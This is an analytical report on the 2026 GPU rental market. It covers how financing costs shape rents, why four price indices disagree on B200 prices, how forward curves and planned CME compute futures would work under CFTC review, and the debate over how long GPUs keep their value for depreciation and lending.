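In the GB300 example, if a customer prepays half the installed cost and the owner credits the prepayment evenly over five years, the owner can charge 32 cents an hour less and earn the same return. If the customer prepays 90%, the owner can charge 57 cents less. At that level the owner's cost of capital hardly matters, because the customer has supplied nearly all the money.

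### What a higher interest rate does to profit

Without large prepayments, the cost of borrowing can determine whether a neocloud makes money. Nishball and colleagues estimate that raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts a project's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. A 10% fall in revenue, with costs unchanged, would reduce the margin by about as much.

The interest rate has a large effect because loans typically cover 70% to 80% of the GPUs' value. A leading neocloud pays roughly 10% when it borrows on its own credit. The rate is lower when the lender can rely on a hyperscaler's promise to pay.

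The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells due diligence to lenders, along with a rental price index and the cost model behind the estimate. It benefits if lenders believe that funding is the main obstacle and that they need better data to judge neoclouds. The estimate still seems sound. If the rent in the GB300 example gives a margin of 14.8% at 5.62%, the same rent gives about 7% at 10%. This drop is a little smaller than the one SemiAnalysis found, but the example uses different costs and a slightly different definition of profit.

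The same calculation shows why smaller customers pay more. At 5.62% interest, the owner in the example needs $3.12 an hour, and at 10% it needs $3.41. If lenders offer the lower rate only for hyperscaler contracts, a start-up has to pay 29 cents an hour more for an identical GPU, even if it never misses a payment.

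## How GPU rental prices are set and measured

Around 1 December 2026, four published indices put the hourly rental price of a B200, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at $8.92, $8.24, $7.21 and $6.62. The highest was 35% above the lowest. For the owner of 10,000 B200s, that gap of $2.30 an hour comes to about $200 million a year.

### Why there is no single price

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that customers rent most GPU capacity on contracts of at least six months, at negotiated prices that rarely appear in any public database. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, describes a fragmented market in which prices form mainly in opaque two-party deals, in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). When CF Benchmarks (2026) launched an H100 index in July, it wrote that no single, transparent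 reference price for renting the chip was widely established.

Prices would differ even if every contract were public, because GPU-hours are not all alike. Thousands of GPUs on one fast network cost more than the same number in separate servers. Location matters to customers who want short response times or have to keep data in one country. Some providers also fix faults faster than others. Payment terms affect the hourly rate too. In the GB300 example above, prepaying half the installed cost lowered the rate by 32 cents.

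A provider's right to reclaim a machine can affect the rental price more than any of these. On 28 November 2026, the GPU cloud company Spheron (2026) charged $11.06 an hour for a B200 on demand and $5.25 for one it could reclaim. That difference is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest indices, though it is for one chip at one company on one day.

A company renting GPUs on demand usually keeps its price fixed for weeks or months, then cuts it if too many machines sit idle or raises it if they are all busy. SemiAnalysis concludes that occupancy is a better day-to-day measure of on-demand demand than price. For longer contracts, buyers and sellers negotiate each deal. Large AI developers mostly sign for four or five years but also sign one-year contracts when they run short of capacity, so SemiAnalysis treats the one-year rate as the most sensitive sign of a shortage.

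Bargaining power shifted abruptly from customers to neoclouds between late 2025 and early 2026. Neoclouds had been competing on price to keep their machines busy before newer chips arrived. By March 2026 they could choose their customers, ask for larger prepayments and pick start dates to suit their own schedules. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, even though the chips had aged.

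### What each index counts

A GPU price index can use advertised prices or completed transactions. Ornn, which publishes such indices, uses only completed transactions, according to Chowdhry's *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). It adjusts these prices for differences in hardware and other variables, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*.

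In a shortage, this method should give a higher reading than advertised prices, because a company with no free machines can go on advertising an old price while customers who do find GPUs pay more. Ornn's B200 reading of $8.92 was the highest of the four. The method's weakness is that Ornn can count only the deals it learns about, which may not be typical.

Silicon Data, a New York company, produces the index that the exchange operator CME plans to use for its GPU futures. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* says the index measures hourly on-demand prices at neoclouds and excludes hyperscalers. Hyperscalers often charge more, so leaving them out probably lowers the index. Silicon Data's reading was $7.21.

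S&P Global's commodity-pricing business, Platts, began publishing GPU prices on 1 December. 吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that Platts makes 16 daily assessments covering four Nvidia chips. Each chip has an on-demand and an interruptible price, and Platts states each price both per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. The B200 figure of $8.24 is presumably the on-demand price. Platts has long priced oil and other commodities that trade without a central exchange, but it has no track record yet in GPUs.

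SemiAnalysis has the lowest figure, $6.62, which is surprising given its method. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and brokers' websites, with hyperscalers weighted more heavily, which should raise the result. Contract prices are usually lower, but only the H100 index includes surveys of them, so they can't explain the low figure.

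One possible explanation is that the index includes interruptible machines. An earlier version of the page called it the ["Spot Selected Index"], and cloud companies use "spot" to mean interruptible.

The name, on a page that SemiAnalysis has since updated, is only a hint. Spheron's prices show how much interruptible machines could lower an average.

The index also has safeguards that reject implausible jumps and carry old prices forward when a source goes missing. These can delay the index, but a short delay would have made the December reading too high, because prices had been falling for several weeks. The gap also existed in April, when SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $3.68 and Ornn's figure late in the month was $4.95, again about a third higher. The exact day matters because prices were rising fast, but the similar ratio suggests that the two companies are counting different things.

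| Index | What it counts | B200, around 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn | Completed transactions, adjusted for hardware and other differences | $8.92 |
| Platts | US prices, with separate on-demand and interruptible assessments | $8.24 |
| Silicon Data | On-demand prices at neoclouds | $7.21 |
| SemiAnalysis | Weighted average across hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces | $6.62 |

All four readings are well above July's rate of about $4.00 for a six-year contract on the newer GB300, so none is a good estimate of what a large AI developer pays.

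### Prices from 2023 to late 2026

SemiAnalysis publishes the longest public series of GPU rental prices. It covers the H100, from Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, and gives a composite index and a typical price range for one-year contracts.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
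| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

(The $6.62 for late 2023 matches the B200 reading for December 2026 only by coincidence.)

The composite fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, and the middle of the one-year range fell by 43%. Most people in the industry expected the decline to continue, because Blackwell GPUs were arriving in large numbers and could do the same work more cheaply.

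The one-year rental rate rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and models that anyone can download and run. Supply also tightened as memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised prices by more than the added cost of memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

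The composite index hardly moved during those five months. On-demand H100s were listed at $2.20 to $3.00 in January and had sold out by February. Someone watching only the composite would have missed the start of the shortage, which is good evidence for SemiAnalysis's own warning that advertised prices often lag the contract market.

Ornn's price for the B200 rose much faster, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to Tunguz. Over the same weeks, the B200's premium over the H200, the best Hopper chip, widened from $0.28 to $1.80, so the H200's price must have risen from about $2.03 to $3.15. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who runs Silicon Data, said that on-demand neocloud prices for the A100, H100 and B200 had risen only 15% to 20% since January, after falling across all chips in 2025.

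Tunguz links the jumps in B200 prices to major AI model releases, each of which came before or during a jump. New models probably increase demand, but developers release them so often that many releases would fall close to a price jump by chance.

GPU rental prices kept climbing into the autumn. B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, even as Anthropic's token prices nearly halved. But by late November, rents were falling. Parekh reports that Ornn's price for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, was by then 24% below its mid-October peak. The H200's price had fallen 16% since early November, and the B200's about 9%.

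If the $8.92 reading followed a 9% fall, the B200's rental price had peaked at roughly $9.80 and then lost only about an eighth of its gain since March. Even the lowest December reading was nearly twice the $3.41 an hour that the owner of the more expensive GB300 needed in the earlier example, although few owners rent out all their machines at on-demand prices.

### SpaceX's price cut

In November SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs by 20% to 35%, from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader cooling in prices, and gave SpaceX as its first example.

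On this reading, customers have become less willing to pay, or expect more choice soon. SpaceX rents out most of its GPUs on short terms, so a change in the market will affect it before it affects neoclouds with five-year contracts. It also has reason to find tenants before Nvidia's next chips arrive in volume in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The new US rule on remote access may also free up GPUs for other customers by cutting off Chinese demand.

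The cut could also mean only that small renters have stopped paying a premium, since the new price is about what SpaceX's large customers were already paying. At the height of a shortage, a start-up that needs a few hundred GPUs has little choice, so a seller can charge it far more per hour than Google pays. Losing that premium would reduce SpaceX's income from small customers but not from large ones.

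Both readings are probably partly right. The end of one company's premium for small customers wouldn't explain why Ornn's prices fell for three different chips, or why the B300's price had been falling since mid-October, before SpaceX's cut and the new rule. But SpaceX's new price is still higher than all four B200 indices, which would be surprising if demand had collapsed. The comparison is loose, since SpaceX's Blackwell clusters may include more expensive chips than the B200. The prices of the next large contracts will be better evidence, because a premium that only small renters paid could disappear without affecting those prices.

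### Spot rates, term rates and forward curves

In commodity markets, the spot rate is the price for immediate delivery. The nearest equivalent for GPUs is the on-demand price, although cloud companies use "spot" for interruptible machines. A term rate is the hourly price that a customer can fix today for a set period, such as one year. A forward rate is today's price for use in a future period, and a forward curve plots these rates over successive dates.

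SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (2026) describes a curve that Silicon Data launched in April. It publishes term rates along with the future on-demand prices that they imply. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* explains that the calculation borrows its logic from interest-rate and commodity markets. In simplified form, ignoring interest:

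forward rate = (long term × long-term rate − short term × short-term rate) ÷ (long term − short term)

Suppose a customer can fix the price of a GPU at $6 an hour for one year or $4 an hour for six years. If the first year of the longer contract is valued at the one-year price, the other five years must average $3.60 an hour to bring the six-year average to $4.

When forward rates are below the spot rate, as here, traders call the market backwardated. Backwardation is consistent with an expected rise in supply or fall in demand. The opposite, contango, is consistent with expected shortages. SiliconANGLE reports that in April some long contracts cost more than on-demand GPUs because customers were anxious to secure future capacity.

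Long-term rates probably depend more on the cost of building new capacity, while short-term rates depend on how scarce GPUs are today. A customer signing for six years can wait for a provider to buy and install chips, so it has less reason to pay far more than they cost. A customer that needs GPUs this week has to outbid others for machines that already exist.

The logic of commodity forward prices works less well for GPUs than for oil. A trader who thinks oil for delivery next year is too expensive can buy oil now, store it and sell it forward, which limits the gap between the two prices. Nobody can store GPU-hours. A trader could rent a cluster for two years and sublet it for the first, but only if the contract allows this. The implied rate also reflects more than expected rents. An owner may accept a lower price on a long contract because the contract helps it borrow, and the curve will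 then slope down even if nobody expects rents to fall.

In November 2025 the curve implied a B200 price of $3.91 a year later, but Silicon Data's index reached $7.21, 84% higher. Silicon Data only launched the curve as a product in April 2026, so the November figure may have been calculated later from older term rates. One year of data on one chip is too little to show that the curve is always too low. The curve probably reflected the common expectation in November 2025, among both customers and owners, that rents would keep falling.

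If an owner had relied on this mistake and agreed in advance to rent out 1,000 B200s for $3.91 per GPU-hour in November 2026, it would have given up about $2.4 million that month, and its customer would have saved the same amount.

Kalshi, an exchange best known for contracts on the outcome of events, derives its price curves from trading in its own weekly and monthly contracts on B200, H200 and A100 prices, according to Markets Media. These curves have an advantage over those calculated from quoted terms because traders risk money on the prices, but a small number of trades could distort them.

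### How an owner would hedge with a future

A futures contract lets two parties fix a price today for a later date. CME planned to list one on Silicon Data's H100 index and one on its B200 index. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each contract at 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for an average month, so a one-cent change in the hourly price changes the contract's value by $7.30. CME would list contracts for 36 consecutive months and settle them in cash instead of computing time.

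Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that an owner of GPUs would sell futures to protect its rental income, and an AI developer would buy them to limit its costs. Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 B200s whose rental contracts end in May 2027, and it sells 1,000 June futures at $7.00 per GPU-hour. If the index settles at $5.00, the neocloud gains $2.00 on each of 730,000 GPU-hours, or $1.46 million, on the futures. If it settles at $9.00, the neocloud loses the same amount on them.

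Its total income per available GPU-hour depends on what happens to its own machines:

| What happens in June | Rental income | Gain or loss on futures | Income per available GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and own rent fall to $5 | $3.65 million | +$1.46 million | $7.00 |
| Index and own rent rise to $9 | $6.57 million | −$1.46 million | $7.00 |
| Index falls to $5, own rent to $4 | $2.92 million | +$1.46 million | $6.00 |
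| Index and own rent stay at $7, but 20% of GPUs are idle | $4.09 million | None | $5.60 |

The hedge works perfectly in the first two rows. In the third, the neocloud's rent falls further than the index, and the future doesn't cover the difference. Traders call this basis risk. When every GPU is rented, the result is:

income per hour = futures price + (own rent − index price at settlement)

The neocloud's risk comes from changes in the gap between its rent and the index. If it always charges $1 more than the index, it will receive $8.00 whatever the market does. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that a hedge can miss if the index doesn't track the capacity a customer uses. An owner of GB300s would have to hedge with a B200 future, and one that rents on yearly contracts would have to hedge with an on-demand price. Between October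 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis's H100 composite stayed flat while its one-year rate rose 38%, so the two can diverge for months.

Idle machines, as in the last row, may be the more serious problem. On-demand sellers tend to hold prices steady at first and let machines sit idle, so the index could stay at $7.00 in the early months of a downturn, and the neocloud's futures would pay nothing while it lost income.

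Selling futures can also drain an owner's cash, because the exchange normally collects losses each day, long before the owner receives higher rents. If an owner had hedged 1,000 B200s for a full year at $3.91 per GPU-hour and every contract had risen to $7.21, it would have owed about $29 million. It might earn that money back in rent later, but only if it could fund the losses in the meantime. Trading fees are small by comparison, at about one cent per GPU-hour for a trader who is not a member of the exchange.

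The 36-month limit leaves the later years of a five-year loan uncovered. An owner could sell new contracts as CME lists them, but only at the market price at that time.

### The regulator's objections

CME intended to start trading on 5 October 2026. In August the CFTC asked for public comments on whether computing was ready for a futures market. It saw benefits in letting companies manage price risk and making prices more visible, but doubted that GPU-hours were standardised or traded enough. It also worried that dominant companies could influence prices.

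US law allows exchanges to list only futures that are not readily open to manipulation. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this requirement is hard to meet when an index uses prices that GPU providers post themselves. A provider could manipulate the index by changing its posted rate, moving capacity into or out of a marketplace the index covers, or timing its deals for the period when the index collects prices.

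For example, an index might average the posted prices of 20 providers equally. If one of them sells 10,000 futures on the index and then cuts its posted price by $2, the index falls by ten cents and the provider earns $730,000. If the provider has no idle machines, the cut costs it nothing, since nobody can rent at the new price. Using only completed deals would prevent this, but a few companies could still influence the index if they dominated the marketplace where the deals took place.

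Exchanges often limit how many futures contracts one trader can hold, and they base the limit partly on an estimate of how much of the commodity is available for delivery. The CFTC asked how to make that estimate for computing capacity, which can't be stored and is mostly committed under private contracts. It also asked whether it should allow futures that settle on data it may be unable to check.

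The commission had received more than 100 responses by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). Supporters, including Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, argue that hedging would make GPU projects less risky and therefore cheaper to finance (Kutler, 2026). DRW backs Silicon Data, as CME Group (2026) disclosed when it announced the contracts, so Wilson has a financial interest in their success. His argument is still reasonable for owners who face rental-price risk, but a futures contract would do little for a project whose main risk is that its only customer stops paying.

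CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained of a double standard because Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't address whether an index can resist manipulation.

On 21 September the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November. According to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), Li replied that extra scrutiny is normal for a new kind of derivative and that a later launch wouldn't change the case for the contracts. *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October Duffy hoped for approval "sooner rather than later". On 11 November, after the deadline had passed, the Chinese news agency Cailianshe reported that the CFTC had delayed approval again.

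Other exchanges have chosen different indices. Intercontinental Exchange plans futures based on Ornn's prices, and Nodal Exchange (2026) announced in September that it would use Compute Desk's. A choice of contracts would let owners pick the index closest to their own rents. It would also split trading among several markets, and an owner selling thousands of contracts in a thinly traded market could push down the price it receives.

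## How long a GPU keeps its value

CoreWeave's accounts assume that a GPU stays useful for six years, while CME's planned futures would stop after three. Investors have argued about the six-year assumption since late 2025, often while meaning different things by a GPU's life. The chip may physically work for eight or nine years. Its accounting life is the number of years over which its owner chooses to spread its cost. Its economic life lasts only while it earns more than it costs to run, which depends on the rental market.

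### Chips rarely wear out

Cloud companies usually retire GPUs that still work. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google switched off its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft had retired the V100 eight years after its launch.

Critics sometimes cite a failure rate of about 9% a year, derived from interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training run. An interruption doesn't always mean a GPU needs replacing, because a restart clears most GPU memory errors. Zeoli prefers the replacement records of Delta, an American research supercomputer with about 1,000 GPUs. Its operators replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year. The H100 figure is very rough because it is based on two replacements in five months, but even several times that rate would leave most of a fleet running after six years.

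How customers treat the chips may matter more. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* cites monitoring data from Aravolta in which depreciation rates for identical GPUs varied by 30–45% between customers.

### What the accounts assume

A company that buys a GPU records its price as an expense spread over the chip's expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. Most large buyers use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount each year.

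A $50,000 GPU costs $8,333 a year if its owner spreads the price evenly over six years, or $12,500 a year over four. If the GPU brings in $15,000 a year after running costs, the owner reports a yearly profit before interest of $6,667 in the first case and $2,500 in the second, although the cash it receives is the same. If the owner assumes six years but scraps the GPU after four, it must record the remaining $16,667 as a loss.

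*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects companies' depreciation policies from their annual reports. None of those companies reports GPUs separately, so the figures cover servers in general or, at CoreWeave, "technology equipment". The table adds Nebius, whose figure dates from 2025 and may have changed.

| Company | Useful life | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Six years | Up from five in January 2023 |
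| Nebius | Four years | – |
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some servers | Up from five to six in 2024, then back to five for some in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated for servers |
| Google (Alphabet) | Generally six years | None stated |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers moved to 5.5 in January 2025 |

On the same day, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of how long servers last, in opposite directions. Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers because AI was developing faster, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025 and cut its net income by $1.0 billion. It had used four years until 2022, according to a filing that theCUBE Research quotes. Meta lengthened its estimate, which cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion. Both companies could be right, because they use their servers differently, but the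 difference between their estimates shows how much discretion managers have.

When CoreWeave began depreciating its servers over six years instead of five, the change lowered its 2023 expenses by only $20 million because its fleet was small. If all of the $9.4 billion that CoreWeave spent on equipment in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers, the sixth year would lower annual expenses on that quarter's purchases alone by about $313 million.

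PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the lifespans of its data centres in July 2026 to soften the cost of its AI expansion. Microsoft's 2026 annual report states no change for servers, so the extension probably applies to the buildings.

### The critics' case

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every two years, and each one does the same work more cheaply. If an old chip is no longer profitable to run after three years, an owner that depreciates it over six reports too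 much profit at first and a large loss later.

Burry's $176 billion estimate is plausible if servers last three years rather than six. Using the shorter life would add that much depreciation over three years on about $350 billion of servers, if all of them were in use throughout. Zeoli puts the four largest buyers' planned capital spending at about $670 billion for 2026 alone. Part of that pays for buildings, but if Burry is right, the understatement of depreciation has probably grown.

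Bitcoin mining offers a precedent. *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post, cites an estimate that mining machines had an economic life of 16 months, while miners' accounts spread the cost over five years. More efficient machines kept arriving and made the old ones unprofitable. The comparison is imperfect because mining machines all compete for a fixed supply of new coins, whereas demand for AI computing has been growing. Critics can also cite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, though he was trying to sell the company's newer Blackwell chips. ARPU quotes him joking that once Blackwells were shipping, "you couldn't give Hoppers away".

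Under US accounting rules, a GPU fleet could lose much of its market value before its owner has to write it down. Rajgopal explains that companies write equipment down only when the total cash they expect from it, without discounting for time, falls below its book value. They usually apply this test to groups of assets.

Zeoli makes a different criticism, which doesn't depend on GPUs having a short life. He uses the example of an H100 bought for $40,000 in the second half of 2023 and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earns about $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and roughly $12,000 a year by the end. The chip earns half of its six-year total in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation is $6,667 every year, so it looks very profitable when new and much less so when old.

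This makes a company with a growing fleet look more profitable, because most of its chips are young. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of a fleet's cash earnings when the fleet grows 50% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. Profit margins would therefore fall by about nine points when growth stopped, even if no chips failed and the accounting policy stayed the same. However, the example starts at the peak of the 2023 shortage. The effect should also be weaker for CoreWeave than for an owner renting on demand, because a neocloud with a five-year fixed contract earns the same amount each year.

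### When a full building makes old chips too expensive

An old chip can become uneconomic while it still covers its own bills, because it occupies power that a better chip could use. Nvidia's newest racks deliver far more performance at similar power levels, as Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers* points out. If the grid connection is fully used, the owner can install new chips only by removing old ones. It should keep an old chip as long as the rent is above:

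running cost of old chip + power use of old chip × (profit on new chip ÷ power use of new chip)

Profit here means hourly revenue minus all costs, including the price of the new chip and a return for investors. In the GB300 example above, the owner needed $2.76 an hour over six years to cover these costs and could get about $4.00 on a six-year contract in July 2026. That leaves a profit of $1.24 an hour, or 66 cents per kilowatt, since the chip and its share of the rack use about 1.9 kilowatts.

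An A100 uses about 0.8 kilowatts with its share of the server, and Zeoli puts its running cost at 40 cents an hour. In a full building it therefore has to rent for at least 93 cents:

$0.40 + 0.8 × $0.66 = $0.93

Zeoli gives A100 rents of $1.02 to $1.58, which are still above the 93-cent threshold. But he finds that the chip's rent has fallen by about 18% a year since Amazon launched it at $4.10 in 2020. If rent kept falling at that rate from $1.30, it would cover the A100's running cost for almost six more years but drop below 93 cents in less than two. The power limit can therefore shorten a chip's useful life by several years.

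The threshold also rises with the profit on new chips. If GB300s rented for $6.00 over the same term, an A100 would have to earn about $1.78 to be worth keeping in place, which is more than it earns now.

Owners often can't replace old GPUs with new ones in the same building. A GB300 rack needs 130 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling, while a rack of H100 servers typically has 35 to 45 kilowatts and most older data centres were built for 5 to 15 per rack. *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* (2026), from a company that lends against GPUs, gives these figures and notes that AI data centres take 12 to 24 months from design to commissioning. A GB300 is therefore unlikely to replace an A100 in an old air-cooled hall. Companies are now installing Blackwells in liquid-cooled buildings, which should suit later GPUs much better, so the Blackwells may be easier to replace than the A100 has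 been.

### Easier work for older chips

Defenders of a six-year lifespan reply that a chip no longer good enough for training can still do other work. SiliconANGLE describes a "value cascade" in which a chip is used for training in its first two years, real-time inference in the next two, and then non-urgent batch jobs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can also keep old hardware productive for longer.

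There is some good evidence that an older GPU can still be the cheapest choice for some models. In September, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compared the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. On fully used chips, a million output tokens cost $0.12 on a rented A100, the oldest of the three chips compared, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. For Llama-2-70B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, the B200 was cheaper than the A100, at $0.16 compared with an estimated $0.28.

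These are costs to a renter, so the A100 does well partly because its rent is low. On the first model, its rent could rise by about a quarter before a fully used B200 became cheaper. The A100 and H100 results come from different test setups, but they still show that a chip launched in 2020 can be competitive on a current type of model.

Ornn also found that customers were renting 90% of listed A100s in September 2026, up from 74% in March. The rent rose 20% over the same months even though 13% more A100 capacity was on offer. Ornn doesn't claim that demand for downloadable models caused this.

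The rise in rents surprised most of the market. In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* had argued that a 70% fall in H100 rents, from over $8 to around $2.50, showed weak demand for older chips. SemiAnalysis recalls financial analysts criticising any cloud company that assumed a six-year useful life for its GPUs. Within months, customers had booked all the new capacity due to come online before late summer. The critics had treated a temporary surplus as proof that GPUs have a short useful life, and their opponents could now make the opposite mistake by treating the shortage as proof of a long one.

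### Do high rents prove a long life?

In the 23 October issue of *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture-capital firm a16z, Sternstein (2026) compared each GPU model's rental price, as reported by Ornn, with a line falling evenly to zero over six years. Every model's price was above its line, by between 9% and 143%.

The firm's crypto arm led a $33 million investment round in Ornn, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*. Besides its futures, Ornn is developing a product that protects owners against a fall in the value of their GPUs, and it wants its market prices to replace straight-line depreciation schedules. Both firms gain if investors start judging chips by Ornn's index. That is a reason to check the comparison, but not to disbelieve the prices, since other sources also show that rents rose sharply.

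Sternstein concedes that the A100 and H100 have spent more time below the line than above it. He argues that this comparison is a little unfair because demand only really took off in April 2026. But a six-year life has to hold on average over all six years, including those when demand is weak.

The result also depends on the starting price. In the second half of 2023, renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour on demand at the peak, or around $3 on a one-year contract. If the price fell in a straight line to zero over six years, it would be $4.00 after three years starting from $8, or $1.50 starting from $3. Zeoli's figure for the spot price in mid-September 2026 is $2.75, which is 31% below the first and 83% above the second.

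A more basic problem is that the line describes a chip's book value, not its rent. A chip's value depends on all the rent it has yet to earn. Suppose its rent, after running costs, falls in a straight line to zero over six years. Halfway through, the rent is half what it was at the start, but only a quarter of the total is still to come. Straight-line depreciation would still value the chip at half its purchase price. Ignoring interest, that method fits only if the rent stays level, and at the halfway point level rent is 100% above the line. So for a chip of that age, rent 143% above the line would be reassuring, but rent 9% above it would not.

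Rents during a shortage mostly reflect current conditions. Ornn's own price estimates are backwardated, meaning that they are lower for later years than for today. They imply that in the fourth and fifth years from now a B200 will rent for 31% of its current one-month price, equivalent to a fall of about 25% a year, while an A100 will rent for 74% of its current price. These are analysts' estimates, so nobody has to trade at them, and long contracts also have lower prices for other reasons. Still, Ornn's data support a long life for the A100 much more strongly than for the chips that companies are buying today.

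The A100 may also be a poor guide to how long newer GPUs will keep their value, because there are relatively few A100s. Zeoli estimates that when a fleet grows 50% a year, 61% of its chips are two years old or younger. Owners can find niche uses for a small, old generation of chips in a fast-growing market, but owners of the much larger Blackwell generation will all need to find such uses at about the same time, in the early 2030s.

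Rents in 2026 are strong evidence that a GPU's useful life is longer than two or three years. A six-year-old A100 rents for roughly three times its running cost, and even in October 2025, when the market was at its lowest, an H100 on a one-year contract earned well above its running cost. But these rents don't show that a GB300 bought for $78,900 will earn enough in its fifth and sixth years to justify its book value.

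### The first renewals

When a customer's contract ends, the neocloud usually leaves the machines in place and sells their hours again, because powered, cooled space is scarce, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explains in *The Second Contract*. The lowest price it will accept is the running cost, as for any idle GPU. A customer that can build its own data centres won't pay more than it would cost to produce the same hour itself, adjusted for speed and for the risk of owning the chips.

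That range is wide, and so far renewals have been near the top of it. CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that runs until 2029, when the chip's design will be nine years old. The customers who renewed H100 contracts at their original rates also show that the chip has kept its rental value for two or three years, longer than almost anyone predicted. However, Anthropic decided to give up its H200s at SpaceX, which is now offering them below the market price, an early sign that GPUs may lose value faster.

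Nearly all of these customers made their choice during a shortage. Bajarin's *Neoclouds* separates customers who expand while capacity is scarce from customers who renew at good prices once they have alternatives, and only the first group has really appeared yet. The largest customers can build those alternatives themselves. Microsoft alone spent $115.9 billion on capital expenditure in its 2026 financial year. CoreWeave has become less dependent on its top customer, whose share of revenue fell from 72% in the first half of 2025 to 40% a year later. The top customer paid more over that period, but revenue from other customers grew faster.

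### What used chips sell for

Resale prices are harder to interpret than rents. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists new 40-gigabyte A100 cards at $10,000 to $12,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and refurbished ones at about $7,800, but a Reddit commenter reported used cards selling for $2,000 to $4,000. Depending on which used price is right, a second-hand A100 keeps between a sixth and three-quarters of the price of a new one. Laurent's figures are asking prices, and the refurbished cards come from specialised dealers, who may charge more for testing them.

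Large neoclouds add little evidence about how well GPUs hold their value, because their loan agreements generally forbid them to sell GPU servers in the normal course of business. Cape Fear Advisors found this restriction at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale. SemiAnalysis concludes that there is no good market reference for what a GPU will be worth at the end of a contract. Nvidia has guaranteed that some leased chips will keep at least 25% of their value, according to Pinsent Masons. This is a cautious forecast, because a six-year depreciation schedule doesn't reach 25% until four and a half years have passed.

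Resale prices for single A100 cards may be a poor guide to those for the next generation. An A100 card can go in an ordinary server, whereas a GB300 comes in a liquid-cooled rack of 72 that few buildings can accommodate. The first owners to resell those racks will probably find fewer buyers, most of them other data-centre operators.

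## How lenders finance GPU fleets

Lenders finance GPU fleets mainly against a customer's signed contract to pay for the capacity, and take the hardware as extra security. Few would lend much against the chips alone, because their resale prices are so uncertain. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues reported that lenders would rarely finance a cluster without a contract or guarantee from a company with an investment-grade credit rating. The most common contract ran for five years.

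A new neocloud is hard to start because the parties it needs wait for one another to commit. Lenders want it to have a customer. To win a customer, it needs shareholders' money to show that it can pay deposits on equipment, but shareholders want both the customer and the lenders in place. A data-centre landlord may also refuse to sign until the rest is settled. Private-equity firms that have financed several neoclouds sometimes bring the parties together.

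### A loan from start to finish

Suppose a neocloud signs a five-year take-or-pay contract to supply 10,000 GPUs. The GPUs cost $50,000 each installed, or $500 million in total. The customer will pay $185 million a year, or about $2.11 per GPU-hour. Building rent, electricity and other running costs come to $61 million a year, which leaves $124 million.

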